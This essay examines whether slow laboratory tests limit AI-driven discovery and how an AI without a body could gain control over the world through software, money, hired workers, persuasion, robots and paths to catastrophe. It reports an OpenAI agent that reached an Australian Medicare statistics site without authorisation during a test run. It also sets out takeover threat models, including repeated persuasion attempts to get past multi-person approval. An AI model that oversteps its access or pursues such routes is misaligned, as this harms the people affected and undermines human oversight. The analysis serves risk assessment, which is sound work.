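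Ideas may not have become harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed American companies' patents over 45 years and found that, on average, companies had come to produce more patents from the same amount of research. Companies whose patenting grew faster also continued to see faster growth in output per worker. However, patents differ in how much discovery they represent, and companies may have started to patent smaller ideas.

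### When the tests run on computers

Research on AI itself should suffer less from slow tests because its experiments run on computers, but they can need a lot of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether better thinking could make up for a shortage of computing power, and its two models give opposite answers. In the first, researchers' labour and computing power replace each other easily, so AI researchers could keep speeding up progress without more chips. The second assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems. The elasticity of substitution is then close to zero, and extra thinking achieves almost nothing without more computing power.

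The answer depends on whether small experiments reliably predict how large systems behave. A shipbuilder can test a new hull on a model in a tank, but only if the full-sized ship will behave in the same way. Similarly, a clever researcher can try thousands of ideas on small AI systems if the improvements also work on large ones, but testing an improvement that shows up only at full scale needs a huge number of chips. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on computing power and wages, and they hope to settle the question with randomised trials.

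More than a year later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still described the evidence as mixed, because nobody knew whether experiments had to grow in this way. It judged that the productivity gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the level at which progress would become self-reinforcing, but that newer systems were probably approaching it. An AI that improved itself by automating AI research could become much better at choosing laboratory tests before running any, but each test would take just as long.

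## What AI has discovered with and without a laboratory

If slow tests are the main limit on AI, its discoveries so far should cluster in fields where people can check answers quickly. By December 2026, AI had made enough discoveries to check this. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the two extremes. In mathematics, a computer can test a proposed solution at almost no cost, so an AI system can produce a huge number of them and keep the ones that work. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and often answers only part of the question.

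### Answers that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics. It withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the AI had solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it tried, so it must have failed on more than 3,300 others.

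Failures like these take little time. Anthropic says an employee who is not a mathematician asked its model Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none of them worked. When he asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of checks against zeros that mathematicians had already calculated. Claude produced a proof that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best figure of 41.6 per cent. (The full hypothesis was settled in November, also with AI's help.) If each of the 650 failures had taken a week in a laboratory, together they would have taken more than 12 years.

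The most surprising result of the autumn concerned a puzzle called 3-SAT. Imagine a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three has to be in the position named. The puzzle is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Since n switches have 2ⁿ settings, trying them all soon becomes hopeless. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that no method can avoid this kind of growth. More exactly, there is some number c greater than zero such that every method needs at least

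2^(cn)

steps on the hardest puzzles. If c were 0.1, for example, every ten extra switches would at least double the work.

OpenAI announced on 26 October that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the AI found a method whose running time is roughly

2^(n × log log n / √log n),

leaving out some constants. The fraction that multiplies n gets closer and closer to zero as the puzzle grows, so no fixed value of c can work. A version of the proof passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Anthropic posted its own refutation the next day, in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). One of its internal models had found the core of the method on 16 October without any human input.

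People did most of their work after the AI had produced the result. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), a China Science Daily report, OpenAI asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead the effort to understand and check the result, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. OpenAI did not pay them. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team produced a clearer one before the release. Within two days of the announcement, other researchers had posted simpler proofs. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes manuscripts like that first version as "a form of raw research data", which experts still have to turn into understanding.

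Experts had relied on the hypothesis for decades, and it was wrong, but the discovery has no practical use so far, such as designing chips or scheduling factories faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

Anthropic has settled another old question, the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, almost every point on it moves, but the axis stays where it is. The problem is whether every transformation of a certain general kind, on a certain infinite-dimensional space, must likewise keep some smaller part of the space within itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that on 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page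 paper, signed by Claude, describing a transformation that keeps no such part. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

Earlier work on the problem was much harder to check. The Swedish mathematician Per Enflo found a counterexample for a broader class of spaces in the 1970s, but his proof was about 100 pages long and did not appear in a journal until 1987. In 2023 he posted an argument that the answer for the remaining case was yes, but Claude's counterexample shows that this argument is wrong.

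Decoding historical ciphers is a smaller example. *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (AFP, October 2026) reports that engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had helped people crack most of the list since mid-September.

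A cipher almost checks itself, because a wrong key produces gibberish and the right one produces French. The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much text this requires. A simple cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, so picking out the right one takes about 88 bits of information. English is so predictable that each letter of a message supplies roughly 3.2 bits, so about

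88 / 3.2 ≈ 28

letters are enough. Napoleon's officers often used harder codes, with numbers for whole words and syllables, and those need longer messages. Even so, the letters had contained their own answers for two centuries. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view that people leave a lot of information unused, although many of these ciphers had probably never had much expert attention.

AI is also making proofs faster to check. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages and took months to verify. In 2024, mathematicians began a project to write a proof of the theorem in the proof checker Lean, which they expected to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude did it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

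Some results are awkward to put into Lean. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes a step so obvious that he had left it out of a written proof, but very complicated to state for Lean. By the time he published the post, OpenAI had released a Lean proof of a result that he had listed as lacking one. Somebody still has to check that the statement Lean verified means what people think it means. Szeider did this for OpenAI's refutation and found that the formal statement was correct but gave a slightly weaker bound than the paper.

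An easy way to check proofs doesn't guarantee that anyone will find one. P versus NP, the most famous open problem left, is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Anyone could check a proposed proof in Lean, yet the problem was still open on 3 December, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Fortnow thinks it needs techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He also admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that in 2022 he didn't imagine AI would find proofs at all within five years.

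AI can do theoretical physics without a laboratory too, as long as the task is to work out what a theory implies. Matt von Hippel, a former physicist, challenged AI companies to do a calculation in his old field that he expected to need an enormous amount of computing. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes how Claude did it about a month later. The calculation concerned a simplified theory that doesn't describe the real world, so no collider could have tested it. Kelly could accept this result without changing his mind, because it didn't show which particles exist.

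### Research on AI itself

An experiment on an AI system takes more time and money than checking a proof, but it needs no cells, chemicals or patients. If AI helps most where checking is quick and inexpensive, it should be speeding up AI research noticeably, though less than mathematics. Two companies' records from the autumn of 2026 seem to conflict on whether it is.

METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined internal data from Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, November 2026). It thought AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic removed from the published version most of the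 evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that the company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

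Some of the disagreement may come from the measures. METR's estimate is about well-specified tasks, while Google DeepMind used an index of its own, and Ord's point about units applies here: the same progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another. The companies may also really differ. About 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. If every change used to take the same amount of human time, and those 88 per cent still did, then even free and instant work on the rest would speed up coding by only

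1 / 0.88 ≈ 1.14 times.

The true figure should be higher, because AI also saves time on changes that people direct. But this estimate shows how a company can have AI write most of its code and still speed up only a little.

Even METR's estimate is far from a fast takeoff, in which AI would go from roughly human-level to overwhelming ability within days or weeks. At twice the old speed, a year's progress takes six months, though progress would soon be much faster if the speed kept doubling.

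Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives a reason to doubt that fast progress in AI research would carry over to everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Reed argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that a system improving itself inside a data centre can practise only on the tests it has there. For most jobs, the available text describes the work but doesn't record how anyone did it. A model that has read a lot of advice about a board game may write well about strategy and still play badly.

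Reed thinks a more efficient learner would not solve this, because it can't learn from data that don't exist. He thinks it couldn't simulate the missing data either, because nobody knows what millions of customers will choose until they choose it. As evidence that test scores can mislead, he cites a comparison in which human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the code changes that automatic graders had accepted.

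METR's estimate fits Reed's argument, since it covers the kind of task that a computer can grade. The ciphers fit less well, because GPT-6 probably wasn't trained specifically to read letters from Napoleon's army and instead applied skills it had learned elsewhere. Reed could reply that codebreaking is done entirely in text, where he expects AI to do best. His argument is also about an AI that stays in the data centre. He doubts that such a system could perfect a way of learning on the job without real jobs to practise on, but an AI already working for thousands of companies would have plenty of them.

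### Enzymes and proteins

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. If an hour of an agent's work equals an hour of a person's, the search amounted to about ten years of full-time work for one person. The databases already existed, so the agents needed no laboratory.

As of early October, however, nobody knew what the enzymes did. CRISPR itself took years of experiments to understand after Francisco Mojica guessed its purpose from DNA databases. A search can show that a stretch of DNA looks interesting, but someone usually has to put it into a living cell to learn what it does.

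People also dispute how much credit the agents deserve. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't read them. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the case shows that AI can search quickly, but it is weaker evidence that it can work out where to look.

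Designing a protein that binds to a chosen target is a different kind of problem, because the answer isn't in any database. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets tested. Specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. UA.News reported that about 11 per cent of the designs bound (*OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, November 2026).

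Whether 11 per cent is a good result depends on how many designs a laboratory can test at once. If the designs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of 20 will bind is

1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90,

and with 40 designs it is about 0.99. A laboratory can make and test 40 proteins side by side, so someone who needs one that binds will probably have it after a single round.

The same 11 per cent success rate would be far too low for someone who couldn't test anything. Suppose a tiny machine needs ten new proteins, each of which has to bind to its neighbour. If the designer picks one design for each, the chance that all ten will bind is 0.11¹⁰, or about one in four billion. Better models will raise the success rate, but even at 90 per cent per protein, all ten would bind only about a third of the time. Binding to a target is also much easier than doing something useful once bound.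 This is the strongest recent evidence against a mail-order story in which the first batch works, but it doesn't rule out a version with a few rounds of testing.

The computing part of the work keeps getting cheaper. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude rewrote more than 30 open-source biology models in just under four weeks, making them about four times as fast on average. In earlier work, Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing for each protein target. Along with the faster models, the company announced a design competition in which a laboratory would test more than 5,000 proteins. Faster software lets people enter more designs, but a laboratory still has to test which ones bind.

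### More ideas than laboratories can test

*AI in Science: Early Insights* is the best study of whether this is happening across science. For the paper, released in September 2026, Mihai Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, listed 2,690 specialised AI models, and surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain.

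The researchers said that AI saved them about seven hours a week. But 44 per cent said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Gamble (2026) adds in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

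Checking AI's work also took up some of the time AI had saved. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu told Hall that 46 per cent of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters. Health and life scientists spent the largest share, because checking can require them to go back to the laboratory.

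These are researchers' own impressions, and Hall notes that the survey recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The study also did not measure the quality of AI's hypotheses. If they are good, the growing backlog means that laboratories are delaying discoveries, but if most are poor, testing them faster would achieve little. Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering, because scientists would not otherwise have queued them. Someone could check this by testing a random sample from the backlog, along with ideas that the same scientists had without AI, and comparing how many of each succeed.

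About half of the researchers said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. That could slow discovery even if every task got faster, because the safest projects are often the least informative.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also treats checking AI-generated ideas as the most urgent problem for science funders. An obvious remedy is to automate the laboratory.

### Robots at the bench

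The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, is a self-driving laboratory whose robots mix powders, bake them in ovens and examine the products with X-rays. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that it works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. Working day and night accounts for only about a fourfold gain over a 40-hour week, so most of the rest must come from faster handling and from running many samples at once. This helps greatly when there are 100 materials to try, but less when each experiment has to wait for the previous one to finish.

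The robots also need people. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the laboratory stops and sends a message to a graduate student, who tries to fix the problem from bed. Early on, the staff had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button.

A more serious problem was uncertainty about what the A-Lab had made. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, its scientists reported that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Other researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the team later corrected the paper. The robots had run the experiments quickly, but interpreting the results reliably was harder. More intelligence could help with that, since the critics found the problems by reanalyzing the published data.

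Most automated laboratories do chemistry or materials science. James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, told Hall that animal experiments are much harder to automate and that the laboratories can be extremely expensive. Automation also can't speed up an experiment that has to wait for a mouse to age.

### Drugs in people

Some drugs that AI helped to discover have now been through trials in people, the slowest kind of test. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a drug target for pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and a molecule that acts on that target, in about 18 months. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a 12-week trial of the drug, rentosertib, in 71 patients. Those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on a placebo could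 breathe out about 20 millilitres less. The result is promising, but the highest-dose group had only 18 people, and the company needs a larger trial to confirm it.

The results came out a little over four years after Insilico chose the molecule. If AI had found the molecule in an afternoon instead of 18 months, the whole process would have taken about 52 months instead of 70, making it only about 1.35 times as fast. This history fits Teslo's argument that better drugs won't automatically bring quicker trials.

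Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules succeeded in the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same as usual. Ten drugs are too few to show much, since a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent could plausibly produce that result. But the difference between the phases makes sense, because chemists have much more data on which molecules tend to be toxic than on whether blocking a particular protein will cure a disease.

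### Other explanations

AI has done best where answers are easiest to check, but mathematics and medicine differ in other ways too, including the training data available. The internet is full of proofs and computer code, and a company can also train a model by giving it problems and rewarding the answers that pass an automatic check. Easy checking therefore helps an AI both while it learns and when it tries to discover something.

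Determining a single protein's structure could take months, but AlphaFold succeeded because biologists had already collected so many structures for it to learn from. AI also did well on old ciphers, which supply far fewer examples but have solutions that anybody can check. It seems that either plentiful answers or an easy way to check new ones can be enough, at least for some problems. Much of medicine has neither. Its literature is enormous but contains relatively few reliable records of what happened when somebody tried a new treatment.

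Effort may also explain part of the pattern. AI companies had good reasons to choose mathematics, because solving a famous conjecture brings publicity and requires no laboratory. Researchers also use AI in other sciences. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites an estimate that the natural sciences produced about 80,000 AI-related publications in 2025, over a quarter more than the year before. But publishing many papers is a different kind of effort from running the leading companies' strongest unreleased models on thousands of problems at once.

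Counting successes per test as well as per month would help explain why AI has made slower progress in biology than in mathematics. If its ideas succeed about as often in both fields but take longer to check in biology, slow tests are the cause. If its ideas in biology also fail more often, AI lacks knowledge or skill there. So far, 11 per cent of the protein designs worked and OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10 per cent of its mathematical problems, but comparing these rates understates AI's ability in mathematics, because designing a protein that binds is now fairly routine and many of the problems had defeated experts for decades.

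Drug trials also take years, so the drugs that have finished them came from AI systems much weaker than those of 2026. If a model designed an excellent drug in December 2026 and it moved at rentosertib's pace, the results of a small trial would come out in early 2031. Until then, we can infer very little about how good the designs are from the absence of such drugs.

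## How a mind without a body can act in the world

Chemists made rentosertib, doctors prescribed it and technicians measured how well patients breathed. An AI acting on its own would have to get people or machines to do such things. Sokolsky considers this a serious handicap. He writes in *Contra EY* that an AI will run on "motionless computers" and will depend on human hands for a very long time.

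The usual reply is that much of the work that changes the world is already mental. An architect can get a tower built in another country by sending drawings and emails, while a bank moves the money. Generals, judges and investors also act mostly by sending instructions. An AI with an internet connection could send the same instructions, so on this view it would lose little by not having a body.

But builders follow the architect's emails because she has a licence, a contract and a client who pays. Luuk calls this kind of power "control" and defines it as the set of actions that an agent is both able and allowed to carry out. Luuk scores an agent's intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) from 0 to 1 and describes its impact as

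IKC + KC + C.

The first term measures what the agent achieves by working things out, the second by following known procedures, and the third through power alone. An agent with perfect intelligence and knowledge but a control score of 0.01 has an impact of only 0.03. An agent that scores 0.1 for both intelligence and knowledge but 0.5 for control has an impact of about 0.56. Dictators of ordinary ability have done enormous harm through power.

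Luuk doesn't offer the formula as a measured law. The formula describes an agent at a single moment, when C is fixed, but the dispute is largely about whether a clever agent could raise its own C. An AI might do so much as an investor can turn a little money into a lot.

### Software

Software is the most direct channel, because a program takes effect as soon as a computer runs it. FrontierCode 2.0 measures whether the people who maintain a program would accept an AI's changes to it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 49.1 per cent on this test, up from 32.4 per cent for the previous version. The model scored 89.3 per cent on part of a test of using a computer.

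A program can affect only what its computer is connected to, and normally only what its permissions cover. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent went beyond its permissions during a test run. While researching public spending on medicines, it gained access to a website that reports statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Mitchell (2026), in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*, reports that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and file names, and that OpenAI had no sign that it had accessed anyone's personal details. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

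The agent had been given an ordinary research task, and nobody had told it to break into the website. By gaining access that nobody had given it, it slightly increased its own control. The damage was small, and much of what the website held was meant for the public. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the breach happened on 18 June, and the Australian government knew nothing about it until OpenAI reported it in September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay and later announced plans for a regulator that would require companies to report such incidents quickly.

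Luuk argues that even if every complex system has a flaw that would let a superintelligence take it over, as some people believe, the AI would still have to find the flaw, get into a position to use it, and act before the defenders responded. Each of these steps depends on how people have built the particular system. The Medicare case can't settle this, because a weakness in one public website doesn't show that a power station's controls have one too.

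### Earning and spending money

An AI that can't do something itself may be able to pay someone else to do it. The best evidence on whether AI could earn the money comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tested AIs on 240 real freelance projects, such as product designs, animations and data analyses. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three people judged each piece of AI work, which passed if most of them thought a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's.

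In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5 per cent of the projects. Some failures were basic, such as corrupted files and, in one case, an eight-second video that should have lasted eight minutes. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Fable 5.2's score of 41.3 per cent may overstate the share of the money it could earn. The best agent of 2025 succeeded at projects worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent, because it mostly succeeded at the cheaper ones. Fable 5.2's successes are worth about $28,000 if they lean towards cheap projects to the same degree, and about $59,000 if they don't lean that way at all. Either sum would probably cover the cost of the computing. At Anthropic's list price, the fee for the median project would buy five million tokens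 (word fragments) of the model's output, although Anthropic also charges for the text the model reads.

Mazeika and colleagues excluded from their test any project that required talking to the client, working in a team or doing anything physical. An AI working as a freelancer would also have to win jobs, and a freelancer whose work fails more than half the time soon gets terrible reviews. The AI could avoid this by submitting only its good work, but many of the 2025 agents failed because they couldn't tell when they had made a mistake. And if thousands of copies of the AI offered to design logos, the price of a logo would fall.

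Spending money is already easier. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) reports that OpenAI has opened its personal agents, called Dots, to people who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) reports that more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set up a rival agent, Meta's Muse, within a month and a half.

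These agents spend somebody else's money, and the owner can disconnect the account or the bank can freeze it. But millions of sellers are getting used to orders that no person typed, so an order from an AI will no longer look odd. Money isn't enough to buy some goods, because their suppliers check who the customers are and what they want the goods for. Those checks matter more as ordering gets easier.

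### Directing people

An AI with money could hire people. The technician who follows its instructions wouldn't have to know who had sent them.

A Russian propaganda campaign shows that people will work for an employer without knowing who it really is. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how Russian operatives set up a research organisation in Latin America, apparently controlled it through an invented identity, and used ChatGPT to help run it. They recruited local people to do research. OpenAI, which investigated the campaign, thinks these employees had no idea who they were working for and did their jobs in good faith.

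This case makes it hard to argue that an AI would have to appear in person to get people to work for it. Real people were behind the invented boss, though, so it isn't a case of an AI hiring anyone. The employees also did fairly ordinary research, and they might have asked more questions if the work had been stranger. OpenAI eventually noticed what the operatives were doing on its service and banned their accounts.

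### Persuading people

Hired workers do what they are paid for, but an AI would have to persuade people to do something they would otherwise refuse. Controlled experiments suggest that AI is good at changing opinions. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model that was already two years old. In some debates the opponent knew a few facts about the participant, such as their age and education. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64 per cent of the comparisons where the two were not equally persuasive. Without the facts it had no clear advantage over people.

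Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran much larger experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 AI models about 707 political issues. The models changed people's views, and in the part of the study with a follow-up, more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect considerably. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which could harm anyone who needs to keep people's trust for long.

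The participants in both studies had agreed to take part, and nobody asked them to do anything difficult or risky. Saying you've changed your mind about a tax policy takes only a click. Getting a bank employee to break the rules is much harder, because the employee could lose their job.

Results outside the laboratory have been mixed. In October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, which covers the Russian campaign and an Iranian one. The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Their AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents, and Antoniuk reports that some of their claims spread widely enough for officials to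 deny them.

Attention probably explains much of the difference. Researchers pay their participants to read what the AI writes, whereas people on social media can scroll past it. People choose to talk to a personal agent or a companion chatbot, so these may be a better guide to AI's potential influence than anonymous comments. The campaigns also mixed AI with older methods, and we can't tell from the evidence how they would have done without AI.

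Luuk thinks that organisations can limit persuasion by requiring several people to approve anything dangerous. Suppose that an AI has a 20 per cent chance of persuading any one official, and that three officials must agree independently. Its chance of persuading all three is

0.2³ = 0.008,

or less than 1 per cent. If it could try the same thing at 100 separate organisations, however, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 55 per cent. Luuk accepts that an AI could exploit weak organisations faster by making many attempts. On the other hand, each attempt would leave officials who had refused, and some of them would raise the alarm. The officials' decisions also have to be truly independent. Three people who all rely on the same AI assistant for advice are closer to one person.

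### Machines that are online

A machine that takes commands over a network will usually carry out any valid command, whoever sends it. An AI without a body could therefore use a robot, a printer or an automated laboratory if it had access to the machine and the skill to run it.

AI models are quickly getting better at controlling robots. In Anthropic's own test on RoboDojo Sim, which measures robot control in simulation, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, up from 27.6 per cent for the previous version. If 64.9 per cent were the chance of completing a single task, the chance of completing five in a row would be about 11 per cent. A simulated robot can try again after a failure, but if a real one drops a glass flask, someone has to clean up before it can continue.

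The supply of robots is a tighter limit. Sokolsky pointed out in 2022 that robots were scarce and that even the simpler four-legged ones ran for only about 90 minutes on a battery. Battery life matters less in a factory, where robots can stay plugged in, but somebody still has to build them. Most of the robots that a superintelligence could take over are welding arms, warehouse carts and vacuum cleaners.

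### Factories and pencils

A commenter whom Sokolsky quotes disputes the idea, sometimes raised by people who worry about AI, that an AI could hack a factory and have it make whatever it liked. Even a highly automated factory makes a particular set of products, and somebody has to physically adjust the machinery before it can make anything else. People also bring in the raw materials, move half-finished goods from one line to another, and test the results. 3D printers, which seem more flexible, can make only certain shapes from certain materials, and the parts usually need finishing and assembling by hand.

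Manufacturing is also slow. A new computer chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to get from raw materials to the end of the line, though buyers seldom notice because the factory always has other chips on the way. If an AI needed five versions of a new chip, and could design each one only after testing the last, manufacturing alone would take 70 to 120 weeks. The commenter could imagine a superintelligence cutting the time per chip to ten weeks, or even one, but it would have to design and install new machines to do so, which would also take time.

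Sokolsky adds the example of a pencil, from Leonard Read's 1958 essay *I, Pencil*. Its wood is cut and moved with saws, trucks and railways, its graphite comes from Sri Lanka, and its rubber comes from Indonesia. Sokolsky concludes that an AI would have to replace the labour of tens of millions of people before it could do without them.

Read drew a different lesson from the pencil. He argued that nobody on Earth knows how to make one and nobody is in charge of the process, yet anyone can buy one for a few pence. On this reading, an AI with money can order a pencil like everyone else, and the size of the supply chain is an obstacle only if the AI tries to do without the people in it or needs something that nobody sells.

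### Skilled hands

If an AI needs something that nobody sells, someone has to make it in a workshop or laboratory, where tacit knowledge matters. The AI could give perfect written instructions and still fail because the person following them can't tell a healthy sample from a spoiled one.

Researchers have tested how far AI advice can make up for inexperience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Roberts-Gaal, Righetti and Torres, 2026) reports the largest trial. The researchers randomly gave 153 people with little laboratory experience either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants spent up to eight weeks on a series of laboratory tasks. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group, and chance could easily account for the difference.

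METR (2026) notes that this is a poor match for the models' test scores. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on questions about what had gone wrong in experiments in their own specialties. Novices also benefit far more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices without it.

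The laboratory result is less conclusive than it sounds, because the two percentages correspond to only about four people in one group and five in the other. The margin of error runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so AI could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. The trial also used models from mid-2025. A trial with late-2026 models might come out differently, particularly if the AI could watch through a camera and interrupt when somebody made a mistake.

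The trial is also weaker evidence here because it is most relevant to an untrained person who wants to misuse AI. A superintelligence that could afford a professional would have no reason to choose a novice, since professionals already have the tacit knowledge. But professionals are also more likely to recognise a dangerous request, and they work in places with safety officers and records, so the AI would face more scrutiny.

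### Three routes to a catastrophe

How much this matters depends on what a catastrophe would require. Luuk describes a fast catastrophe, one that happens within minutes to a couple of weeks, as a chain of conditions. A superintelligent AI must exist, and it must either know enough already or be able to learn the rest quickly. It must then quickly turn that knowledge into control over something dangerous and use that control to do harm.

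On the first of Luuk's three routes, the AI needs only permission to use something dangerous that already exists, such as nuclear weapons. It would not have to invent or test anything, so slow experiments offer no protection. People rely instead on physical keys, separate approvals and systems that are not connected to the internet.

Sokolsky plays down dangers of this kind because humans could bring them about without AI. He mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. But a danger is more worrying if it needs no new technology. Nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, partly because everyone who controlled them had a country to lose, and an AI might not have that reason for restraint.

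The second route is purely digital. The AI may lack some knowledge at first, but it can learn by trial and error at the speed of a computer. Luuk accepts this as the main exception to the argument from slow experiments. The danger is greatest where a command takes effect without any physical step, as with automatic financial transfers, because the harm may be complete before anybody can intervene. The danger would be lower where engineers could disconnect the system and run it by hand. Nobody knows how many deaths a purely digital attack could cause, but the number depends heavily on how long people would have to manage without the services it disrupted.

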